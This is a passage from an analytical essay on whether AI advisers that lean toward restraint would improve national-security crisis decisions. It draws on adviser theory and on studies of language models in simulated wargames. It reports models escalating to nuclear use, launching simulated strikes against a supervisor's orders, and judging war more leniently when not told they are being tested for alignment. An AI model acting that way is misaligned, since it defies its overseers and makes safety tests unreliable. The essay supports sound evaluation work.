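Three years later, the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that a rational decision maker may do best to consult sources that share their own leaning, even when neutral advice is just as easy to get. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied the idea to foreign policy. A biased adviser who makes an unexpected recommendation warns a leader about a bad policy in a way that a neutral adviser cannot. If a general who nearly always favours force says to hold back, the evidence against force must be strong.

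To see what this means for a dovish adviser, suppose Westria's radar shows what may be an attack. The president puts the probability that it is real at 0.6 and must either strike or hold. For now, assume that a wrongful strike and a missed attack are equally bad. Without advice, the president strikes and has a 0.4 probability of being wrong.

A dovish adviser always recommends holding when there is no attack, and does so half the time when there is one. A recommendation to strike therefore means that the attack is certainly real. After a recommendation to hold, the chance of a real attack is 0.3/0.7, or about 43%, which is low enough for the president to hold. The president is wrong only when the adviser recommends holding during a real attack, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

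A hawkish adviser says "strike" whenever there is an attack, and also half the time when there is none. Its "hold" therefore means there is certainly no attack, while its "strike" raises the chance of one from 60% to 0.6/0.8, or 75%. If the president follows this advice, he is now wrong only when the adviser says "strike" and there is no attack, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

Either adviser is better than none, but this president gains twice as much from the hawk. If the president had thought an attack less likely, with a probability of 0.4, the two advisers' figures would swap. Without advice, the president would hold and be wrong with probability 0.4. The dove would cut that to 0.2, and the hawk only to 0.3.

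The size of the loss from each error also matters. In the table, the probability of attack stays at 0.6, the loss from a missed attack is 1, and the loss from a wrongful strike varies. Each entry is the expected loss for a president who makes the best use of the advice.

| Cost of a wrongful strike | No adviser | Dovish adviser | Hawkish adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
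| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The dove is the better adviser once a wrongful strike is more than 1.5 times as bad as a missed attack. When it is three times as bad, the hawk is useless because its advice to strike no longer gives the president enough reason to act. In the top row, the dove is useless because a president who fears a missed attack that much will strike whatever the dove says. A false alarm in a nuclear crisis probably belongs near or beyond the bottom row, at least for a state whose forces could survive a first strike and retaliate later.

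In every case, the dovish adviser is more useful than the hawkish one exactly when the president would have held without advice. This is a problem for the proposal, because it means a conflict-averse adviser most helps leaders who are already cautious. A leader inclined to strike would do better to choose a hawkish adviser and watch for the rare occasions when it recommends holding.

The calculation also assumes that the president knows how often each adviser errs. Leaders learn this about a colleague over years of meetings. Developers could measure an AI system's error rates in tests, but those rates would apply to a real crisis only if the tests resembled it, and an update to the system could suddenly change them.

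### Whether leaders start out tilted towards force

So far the president's own estimate has been sound. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon doubt that leaders' estimates are sound. In "Why Hawks Win" (*Foreign Policy* magazine, 2007), they argued that common errors of judgement make hawkish advice more persuasive than it deserves to be. They described seven such errors at greater length in *Hawkish Biases* (2009).

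Several of these biases would affect the blockade. People tend to explain an opponent's behaviour by its character and neglect its circumstances. In a classic experiment, readers of essays about Fidel Castro inferred the writers' real opinions from the essays even when told the writers had been assigned a side. Westria's president may attribute the blockade to Estmark's aggressive nature and overlook an election there. People also assume that their own good intentions are obvious. In 1950 the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, thought it was clear to China that the United Nations forces advancing through Korea did not threaten it. China then sent in hundreds of thousands of troops.

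Other biases get in the way of a settlement. People feel losses more strongly than equal gains, so each side feels its own concessions more than the ones it receives. Most people would rather take a 90% chance of losing $1,000 than lose $900 for certain, and a government that is losing a war may fight on for the same reason. People also value an offer less when it comes from an opponent. In one study, Israeli Jews rated an Israeli government peace plan less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians.

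If leaders do have this bias, the worked example changes. Suppose the true probability of an attack is 0.4 but bias leads the president to believe it is 0.6. Without advice, the president strikes and is wrong with probability 0.6. The dove reduces that to 0.2 and the hawk to 0.3, so this president is better off with the dove. But a president who believes the probability of an attack is 0.6 will calculate that the hawk is the better choice, so the bias that a dovish adviser might correct also gives the president a reason not to appoint one.

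Kahneman and Renshon's thesis has several weaknesses, some of which they admit. Most of the evidence comes from experiments unrelated to war. Nobody can show that a particular bias caused a given decision, so they offer the biases as hypotheses for historians to check. They found "no deep reason" for the pattern and do not claim that it always holds. They also accept that suspicion is sometimes right, and that European politicians in the 1930s might have done better to attribute Hitler's conduct to hostile intentions.

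In his Bet On It post *Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases*, the economist Bryan Caplan makes the more basic complaint that they never ask whether each bias could also favour doves. Some plainly could. Loss aversion makes people cling to the status quo, which in peacetime is peace. Kahneman and Renshon concede that overconfident leaders may overrate their talent for diplomacy as easily as their armies. It is therefore uncertain whether the biases favour hawks or doves overall, and the answer probably depends on whether a war has started and which side has more to lose.

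Group discussion does not seem to remove the biases. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, tested three of them in large group experiments and found groups about as susceptible as individuals. If the hawkish tilt exists, a president cannot count on discussion with advisers to remove it.

### What human advisers do to decisions

The best evidence that an adviser's slant affects policy comes from American archives. For *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) collected records of 2,685 meetings between presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They estimated how hawkish each of the 1,134 participants was by comparing their biographies with those of foreign-policy professionals who had answered surveys about the use of force. They also identified 950 decisions about adversaries, of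 which 702 were conflictual, ranging from threats to the use of force.

Advisers mostly recommended what their dispositions would suggest. Those at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72% more likely to recommend conflictual policies than those at the 20th. Calvert's reasoning implies that advisers might persuade more by arguing against their own dispositions, but on average they did not do so.

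The president's decisions followed the balance of the discussion. When Jost and colleagues weighted each adviser by their share of the talking, the expected number of conflictual decisions per meeting rose from 0.14 with the most dovish group to 0.42 with the most hawkish. The president's own hawkishness had no consistent effect, although eight presidents are too few to settle that. Advisers' influence persisted in crises, and it was no weaker when their views differed from the president's. This last finding is encouraging for the proposal because it suggests that hawkish leaders do not discount dovish advice as heavily as the worked example implies they should.

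These are correlations, and presidents choose whom to appoint and invite. Jost and colleagues compared meetings within the same administration and on similar topics to limit the effect of those choices, but could not remove it. The comparison is also between extreme groups, and adding one dovish adviser to a group of eight would move its average only a small part of the distance between those extremes.

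Advisers can also do political damage to a leader who ignores them. The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders (2018), in *Leaders, Advisers, and the Political Origins of Elite Support for War*, used a survey experiment and a study of the 2009 decision to send more troops to Afghanistan. She argues that presidents make concessions to the advisers whose public opposition would hurt them most. Generals are an obvious example. Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018), in *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, found in survey experiments with nearly 12,000 completed interviews that public opposition to an intervention grew when respondents learned that senior officers opposed it.

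In Brookings' *The Insiders' Game* (2024), a talk about her book, Saunders describes a "doves' curse". Democratic presidents fear looking weak, so they bring hawks into their administrations and then have to listen to them. To stay out of a war safely, such a president needs the support of a known hawk, so that people can say "even John Bolton" thinks fighting is a bad idea. Hawks demand a lot in return for that support, while doves will often back a hawkish president's war in return for something procedural, such as a vote in Congress. Saunders thinks the curse helped draw Democratic presidents into the wars in Korea and Vietnam.

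Leaders may have reasons never to appoint a dovish adviser. In *Foreign Policy Appointments*, Malis (2024) built a formal model in which a leader picks an adviser to deter foreign rivals, get accurate advice and please voters. In general, leaders of either party in the model never choose advisers with a dovish bias, and both choose hawks if they value deterrence enough. Malis also examined cabinets in 58 countries from 1963 to 2021. Leaders from dovish parties were more than twice as likely as those from hawkish parties to choose ministers from other parties or with no party. That pattern fits the model, but it doesn't show that leaders chose ministers for the reasons in the model.

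### Hearing both sides

A president can take advice from both doves and hawks. In 1972 the political scientist Alexander George proposed "multiple advocacy", in which officials with opposed views argue their cases and the president listens like a magistrate. A neutral official, the custodian, makes sure that every view is heard. George thought the system would work only if the advocates had roughly equal influence, information and skill, the president took part, and there was enough time for debate.

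In the worked example, with equal costs again, a president who hears both advisers can treat the dove's "strike" and the hawk's "hold" as conclusive. When the dove says "hold" and the hawk says "strike", the president learns nothing and falls back on the original estimate. The overall chance of error is 0.2, whether that estimate was 0.6 or 0.4. The more suitable adviser alone would do as well, but the president would have to know in advance which one that was. If the two kinds of crisis are equally common, having both advisers instead of only one reduces the president's error rate from 25% to 20%.

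Consulting fewer advisers can serve a leader better when advisers tailor their advice to get the decision they want. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a like-minded but less informed adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the better-informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may do better to stop consulting the like-minded one, because that keeps the better-informed adviser truthful.

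### An adviser with no constituency, rank or power to resign

An AI adviser cannot resign in protest, give an interview or run for office, so most of the pressure that Saunders describes disappears, along with some of the adviser's influence. In Malis's model, a minister's private influence over the leader depends partly on the threat to criticise the leader in public. A president can ignore an AI adviser without risking such criticism, which also helps to keep Westria's threats credible. The risk would return if someone leaked the advice or an inquiry published it after a failed war.

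An adviser known for restraint also provides poor political cover for restraint, because voters would expect it to oppose a war. By Calvert's logic, voters would give the most weight to its rare recommendations to fight. A hawkish president who wanted a war might value the adviser for that reason, and might keep rewording the question until it recommended fighting.

Jost and colleagues stress a different route to influence, which is more likely to apply to AI advisers. Advisers shape decisions by supplying information, defining what kind of problem the leader faces, and recommending a course of action, and a machine can do all three without any rank. It can also suggest options that nobody has raised, such as the private offer to share the gas revenue. This may be the main benefit of an adviser that looks for settlements, but the examples above leave it out because they allow the president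 only to strike or hold.

It is less clear whether leaders would listen to such an adviser. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh 2024), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes a workshop in which experts imagined having an AI assistant during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They immediately asked how it worked, and they wanted to weigh its suggestions against those of the people in the room before trusting it. Yet one participant compared having such a system in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, so a machine with no official rank might still gain a great deal of informal influence. This was a single workshop with an imaginary system, and it does not show how far people would defer to a real one.

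An AI adviser may have no constituency, but its advice could still reflect the interests and expertise of the department that owns it. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the best-funded departments to build the most capable systems, which in the United States would probably strengthen the Department of Defense. In *Informing the Leader*, Schub analysed 5,400 texts from American Cold War crises and found that the positions human advisers held affected both what they told leaders and how certain they sounded. Some concentrated on an enemy's military strength, and others on its politics, which is harder to assess. An AI system built on a defence ministry's data could describe Estmark's ships very precisely but offer little on whether Estmark's government wants a way out. If only one side of the argument had such an adviser, that could also upset the balance that George's system requires.

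### The just-war case for advice on prudence

The just-war tradition, a body of thought about when force is morally acceptable, gives leaders a moral reason to want better forecasts. One principle is that a state should not go to war without a reasonable prospect of success, because war ruins innocent lives and it is wrong to do that for nothing. A more recent principle is that leaders should avoid limited force, such as a single missile strike or a commando raid, if it is likely to grow into open war. Applying either principle requires estimating a probability, which an AI adviser might provide.

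*AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026) sets out the case for AI advisers before rejecting most of it. The argument is that governments have often overrated their chances in war and underrated the costs, and have gone to war out of revenge, fear and frustration. A machine has no grievances and could search far more data for signs of how an adversary will respond.

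Better engineering might reduce some of the problems Renic raises, such as biased training data and systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect. A deeper problem is that "success" has no agreed meaning. For Ukraine it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering everything lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state, and each would have a different probability. Morale, will and luck are also harder to measure than material strength. American officials in Vietnam relied on body counts and badly misjudged how long their opponents would go on fighting. An AI system would surely have correctly predicted a quick NATO victory in Libya in 2011, but the country fell apart afterwards. Renic's main fear is that leaders given a confident estimate would stop asking what they are fighting for and what sacrifices a just peace would require.

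Forecasting errors can also favour an aggressor. In February 2022, many Russian and Western experts expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. An adviser that shared their view and leaned towards restraint might well have told Kyiv to seek terms. Yet most writers in the just-war tradition accept that a weaker state can be right to defend vital values against great odds. An estimate of Westria's chances of holding the island is therefore not enough to decide whether it should try.

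Renic also worries that working with these systems will encourage "action bias", a preference for acting over doing nothing. His example is goalkeepers who dive at penalties when they could stay put. An adviser that often recommends waiting might counteract this bias. But if it produced a new list of options every few minutes, it could also encourage the bias, even if it ranked the peaceful options first.

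An adviser could partly answer the objection about success by forecasting narrower outcomes, such as the chance that Westria still governs the island in a year or that more than a thousand people die. The president would then have to decide which outcomes are worth the risk. Morale and luck would still be as hard to measure, so the forecasts would still need wide margins of error.

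## What AI models recommend in simulated crises

A government that wants a conflict-averse adviser would probably start from a commercial language model. Elbaum and Panter (2025) note in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that companies often base the versions they offer to governments on their publicly known models. How such models behave in simulated crises is some of the best evidence on whether engineers can build the adviser the proposal needs.

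### The first wargames

Much of this research follows an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), which Elbaum and Panter describe. In each game, a single model ran eight imaginary countries, each with a history and a set of aims. Over 14 simulated days, the countries chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. Some games began in calm, others with an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers tried five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. All five escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, but that most of the models occasionally took violent or nuclear action.

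GPT-4-Base escalated more than the other models. It was also the only one not trained with human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and developers reward the kind people prefer. This was an early hint that training affects restraint, though it rests on one model.

The same 2026 paper describes a 2025 follow-up study of twelve newer models, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1, in which the problem persisted. Better reasoning did not reduce the risk, and models launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

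Later researchers have mostly changed how they question the models. They have named real countries, asked for advice instead of decisions, repeated the same prompt to see whether the answer stays the same, and varied one fact at a time to see which facts change it.

### Three models in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed wargame. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

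On every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that pushed the action one to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident knew the increase was unintended.

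The models chose from a list of 30 actions, an updated version of the "escalation ladder" that the strategist Herman Kahn drew up in the 1960s. They saw each action described in words, without the number Payne gave it for the analysis. Complete surrender is −95, a return to pre-crisis positions is 0 and all-out conventional war is 100. The nuclear steps begin at 125 with an announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration, and end at 1,000 with an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each of four levels on this scale.

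| Model | Nuclear signalling (125+) | Tactical nuclear use (450+) | Threat of strategic strikes (850+) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column overstates how readily GPT-5.2 chose all-out war. In both of its all-out wars, it had chosen a lower step, once a final warning and once a campaign of tactical strikes, and the accident rule escalated that choice to all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war, in a single game. The high rates of tactical nuclear use are harder to discount. Nuclear-level actions also worked poorly as threats, since opponents backed down after only a quarter of them.

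Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, such as a symbolic gesture of restraint, a ceasefire proposal and, at the extreme, surrender. No model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action any model chose was returning to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices.

The game's rules explain at least part of this result, which looks bad for an adviser meant to find settlements. Territory moved towards the side that had taken the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap in escalation between the two sides' actions, and one side's gain was always the other's loss. A side that made a concession therefore lost territory, and the game had no equivalent of sharing the gas field. Payne also gave the leaders personalities, and described one of them as unpredictable and dramatic. The personalities can't account for everything, because the models kept their distinctive styles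 whichever leader they played. Still, the game is better evidence of how models fight when told to compete than of whether they can recommend a compromise.

### Passivity and restraint

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently depending on whether a game had a deadline. In games without a deadline, the median of its highest action was 175, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games, and it lost all four games against the other models. In games with a deadline, the median rose to 900, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game, and it won six games out of eight.

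GPT-5.2's losses fit the objection that a state with a reputation for restraint invites pressure. It had stronger nuclear forces than its opponents in the open-ended games, but they learned that it would not use them and kept up the pressure. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, and hardly any territory changed hands.

In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was passive rather than conflict-averse. It often recognized that its position was worsening but neither defended it nor offered terms. Waiting makes sense only while more turns remain. In one game, rights to a mineral deposit would go to whichever side held more territory at the end of turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn, reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", launched a tactical nuclear strike and won.

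Payne suggests that training with human feedback gave the model a high threshold for escalation but no fixed limit. This is a hypothesis, since only OpenAI knows the training details. GPT-5.2 still showed some restraint under the deadlines. It described its strikes as limited to military targets and never itself chose all-out war.

For Westria, an adviser like this could be worse than a consistent hawk. It might recommend patience from Monday to Wednesday, while the island used up its food, and then recommend sinking a ship on Thursday night. Neither the president nor Estmark would have had any warning of the change, and little time would be left for a private offer. In two of Payne's games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of not following through on its threats just before GPT-5.2's strikes destroyed Gemini.

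Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story around it. In one deadline scenario, both sides were told that whoever hesitated faced annihilation, and in another they were told that "all options must be considered". *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) helps a little, because every decision in its experiment falls in the final round. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch in 90% of runs when its side was about to lose, and in none when the sides were level or its side was ahead. Since the timing was the same in every case, the prospect of defeat made the difference. This is one model in one artificial game, but the result suggests that testers should watch how an adviser behaves when its side is losing, whether or not time is short.

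### Asking for a recommendation

Payne's models played heads of state, who have to act. An adviser can instead set out several options, point to missing information and leave the choice to someone else. A model might well be more cautious in one role than in the other. Several of these experiments had models give recommendations, but none changed the role while keeping everything else the same.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on more than 66,000 questions about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, generated by varying the countries in 400 expert-written scenarios. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

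The same research group then tested eight newer models on nuclear policy in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked each model to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, and repeated every question five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up between 8% and 23% of each model's answers, with the Chinese models ERNIE lowest and GLM highest.

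The models often gave different answers to the same question. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% of them a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. A president who asked such an adviser the same question on two consecutive days could be advised to threaten nuclear war on one day and to respond conventionally on the other, even if the crisis had not changed. More consistent models were not necessarily more restrained. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, and it recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, but it also recommended no escalation more often than any other.

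The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. On average, they recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because states have different doctrines. For example, a quarter of the answers for China that the researchers read closely mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But the difference means Westria can't rely on a test in which the model was advising another country.

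Models that showed restraint in a crisis did not always favor agreements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models on escalation and never recommended nuclear use, but it advised against cooperating on arms control more often than five of the other seven models did.

Fixed options may prevent models from suggesting deals they would otherwise propose. The benchmark's options did not include a conditional offer or a private message, which is what the adviser in the blockade recommends. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a small sample of questions with "none of the above" added, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. This is the most encouraging result for a settlement-seeking adviser, but it is based on very few answers, and arms control is a calmer subject than a blockade.

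Touchent's experiment also used the model as an adviser, but with much harsher instructions. Touchent told the model that its leaders expected to win, did not mention civilians, and gave the opponent no nuclear weapons and no way to retaliate. Launching always won the game, and GPT-5.2 recommended it in 93–100% of runs, depending on the scenario and the language of the prompt. GPT-5.2 appears in three of these studies, so comparing its results shows how much the set-up can change them.

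| Study | Role of GPT-5.2 | Set-up | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Head of state | No deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Head of state | Deadline | 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser | One of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Adviser | Told to win; no retaliation possible | 93–100% of runs |

The figures count different things, and a whole game offers many more chances to use a weapon than a single question. But they still vary too widely to describe GPT-5.2 as restrained or aggressive without stating its instructions. The two adviser rows differ more than the two head-of-state rows, so calling a model an adviser does not make it cautious.

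The tone of the advice is not a good guide to its severity either. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the briefings and options that groups of students had used in four crisis exercises. Three of the exercises had a second round, in which every model chose significantly more severe actions. The students escalated too, so this may have been a sensible response to events. But the models kept explaining their choices in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk. A president who read only the explanations might not notice that the recommended actions had become harsher.

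### What the answers depend on

A researcher can find out what drives a model's judgement by changing one fact at a time. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) told six models that they led a country deciding whether to launch a military intervention. Seven facts, such as the probability of victory and the number of civilian casualties, were each either high or low, which gave 128 versions of the scenario. Each model scored every version ten times, from 0 (definitely do not invade) to 100 (definitely invade).

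The average score was 19, so the models leaned against war. Each model's average ranged from 2.8 for GPT-5 to 39.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Strong domestic support raised the score by about 14 points and a high probability of victory raised it by about 13, while high foreign civilian casualties lowered it by only 6.

This kind of restraint has a weakness. If governments tend to overrate their chances, as Renic argues, their staff will give the adviser forecasts that are too hopeful, and it will object least when an objection is most needed. A leader can also change the adviser's answer by describing the war differently. GPT-5's average score was 2.7 when the stated aim was to secure strategic interests, but 19.3 when it was to defend an ally and 19.8 when it was to prevent mass atrocities. Those aims may be good reasons to score a war higher, but a government is also likely to cite them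 for a war it has already decided on.

Another problem, illustrated by GPT-5's low scores, is that a president learns little from an adviser whose answer is no almost regardless of the facts. In the basic version, without a stated aim, GPT-5's median answer was zero, and the seven facts explained only about 6% of the variation in its answers, compared with at least 62% for every other model.

A follow-up, *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), tested 20 models, including the newest in any of these studies, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The models judged whether to start a full-scale war to force another government to change its policy. Half of the prompts began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". That sentence lowered the average willingness to go to war from 20.7 to 7.3, with a drop in all 20 models.

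The extra sentence mainly reduced the weight the models gave to the chance of success and to domestic support, and did not clearly increase the weight they gave to civilians. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell from 26.8 to 0.06, which means it rejected nearly every war whatever the facts.

A defence ministry that openly tests an adviser may therefore see more restraint than its president will get in a crisis. If Estmark runs its own copy of the model and the copy treats the questions as a test, Estmark may also conclude that Westria's adviser is more restrained than it is, and attack as a result. Chupilkin used an unusually blunt cue, so subtler signs of a test might have a smaller effect. The results do not show that any model was trying to deceive its testers.

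### Making a model less escalatory

Users can reduce escalation without technical skill, at least in a simple game. Elbaum and Panter reused Rivera and colleagues' wargame with the neutral starting scenario and a small model, Mistral-7B. They chose this model because its developers had done less than others to train it away from harmful answers, so they expected it to escalate readily. Each action had a score, from −2 for the most peaceful to 60 for a nuclear attack. They ran each version of the game ten times.

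They tried two kinds of change. One lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. The other added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | not given | 8% |
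| Instruction to write down how to balance aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to write down ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

No nuclear attacks occurred with the de-escalation instruction. Some escalation remained in every version, and by the last day the best methods had reduced it by only about 40%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature.

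Elbaum and Panter's result shows that a user can lower a model's average level of escalation, but not that the advice got better. The scoring treats peace talks and disarmament similarly, so it does not distinguish an adviser that seeks settlements from one that concedes everything. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the countries achieved their aims. Lower temperature may reduce the average simply by producing fewer random nuclear attacks, which score so high that a few can raise it a great deal. That would make the model more predictable without changing its most likely response.

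Wording can also make a model less restrained. In one of Touchent's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning and had no need to strike. It recommended a launch in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Touchent then added an instruction to write all analysis in English, and the launch rate rose to 93%. When the instruction specified Japanese instead, with the rest of the prompt still in English, the rate was 37%. Touchent thinks that reasoning in Japanese may draw on moral associations that nuclear weapons have in Japanese writing. Few people would expect an instruction about the language of the analysis to affect whether an adviser recommends nuclear war. A ministry could not rely on the choice of language to prevent such recommendations either, because five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs in every language.

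If an adviser's restraint depends on 50 words in its prompt, an official who wants a different answer can delete them, perhaps without the president knowing. Developers could instead train the model to show restraint, which would be harder to undo, but GPT-5.2 had such training and its restraint still failed.

### What would count as evidence of stable restraint

A convincing test would put the system in the job it is meant to do. The system would receive the briefings and standing instructions it would have in service, advise a person who makes the decision, and write its own recommendations instead of picking from a list. Testers would hide from the system that it was being tested, as well as they could, and compare the results with those from a test it had been told about.

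They would also vary the deadline and the threat of defeat separately, which Payne's scenarios did not do. An adviser whose restraint is stable can still change its advice when the stakes change. Westria's adviser should recommend a firmer response if Estmark's troops are landing than if Estmark's ships are waiting offshore. Its advice should not change because someone rewords the briefing, asks again or translates the question.

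The hardest part is to test whether the adviser recommends action when holding back is wrong. Most of the studies above measure only how often a model escalates, so a system that always recommends waiting gets a perfect score. Suppose testers write 100 crises, and the best course is to pause and make an offer in 80 of them, while in the other 20 a pause loses something vital. One system recommends a pause in all 100. Another recommends a pause in 78 of the 80 and in 5 of the 20. The first looks more restrained because it recommends a pause in 100% of the crises, compared with 83% for the second, but it gives bad advice 20 times and the second only 7 times. Testers need to report both how often a system recommends a pause when it shouldn't and how often it fails to recommend one when it should.

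Testing whether a model recommends the right action requires knowing what the right action is, and experts often disagree about what a government should do. For this reason, Jensen and colleagues did not score answers as right or wrong. Simple bargaining games avoid the problem because the right answer can be calculated. In Fearon's example, two players bargain over $100 and war is worth $30 to each, so an adviser should recommend rejecting a final offer of $10 and accepting one of $40. Its advice should be the same whichever player it advises and however little time is left. A system that recommends accepting the $10 concedes too much, and one that recommends rejecting the $40 is not conflict-averse. Such games leave out fear, deception and domestic politics, so passing them would be a minimum requirement. Past crises are more realistic, but a model's training data probably includes how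 the famous ones ended.

The number of runs also matters, because a single terrible recommendation could outweigh a thousand good ones. Touchent ran each combination of model, scenario and language 30 times. If a model recommends no launches in 30 independent runs, the true rate at which it recommends them could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That upper limit falls to about 1% after 300 runs without a launch recommendation, and to 0.1% after about 3,000. These figures apply only to crises like those tested.

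These results also hold only for the version tested. Payne expected newer models to soon replace the three he tested, and by September Chupilkin was testing GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model may behave differently when given new instructions, documents and tools. After each such change, a ministry would have to repeat the tests, including those in which the right advice is to fight.

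## What governments have accepted and refused

A defence ministry might not want a model even if it passed all of those tests. Governments have said a good deal in public about whether a human must make the final decision, mostly on nuclear weapons, but very little about whether an AI adviser should favour restraint or escalation. The closest evidence on that question comes from a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

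### Promises that a human will decide

In November 2024 the American president, Joe Biden, and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that their countries would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes this commitment. It covers only the decision to use the weapons, so a president could keep it and still launch because an AI system recommended it, or let a system draft and issue nuclear threats.

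Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025, the yearly law that sets much of American military policy, also covers only nuclear weapons. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), the section calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, which usually means that a system cannot act until a person approves.

France and Britain have gone further, at least on paper. The General Assembly quotes their long-standing policy of keeping human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". An adviser informs decisions, so on a natural reading humans would have to stay involved in producing the advice as well as in acting on it. The wording does not specify how much involvement is enough.

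The main American rule for conventional weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and it doesn't cover software that advises a president on whether to send a convoy.

"Appropriate" is also open to interpretation. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, notes that people often use "appropriate human judgement" and "meaningful human control" interchangeably. The first concerns a commander's ability to weigh whether to use a technology at all, and the second concerns the time and place of a particular operation. Neither term has much international agreement behind it.

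### The vote on AI in nuclear command

In resolution 80/23, adopted on 1 December 2025, the General Assembly demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the systems that states use to command their nuclear forces and communicate with them, including any that use AI. The demand covers more than the launch decision, because these systems also help leaders follow events and plan a response. The Assembly also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The dangers it lists include distorted information, less time to respond, and false or misleading outputs.

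The resolution is not legally binding. Mexico introduced it, and its delegate told the committee that the draft set up no new process and had no budgetary implications, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Even so, no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* reports 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of them have or are believed to have nuclear weapons, and the other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

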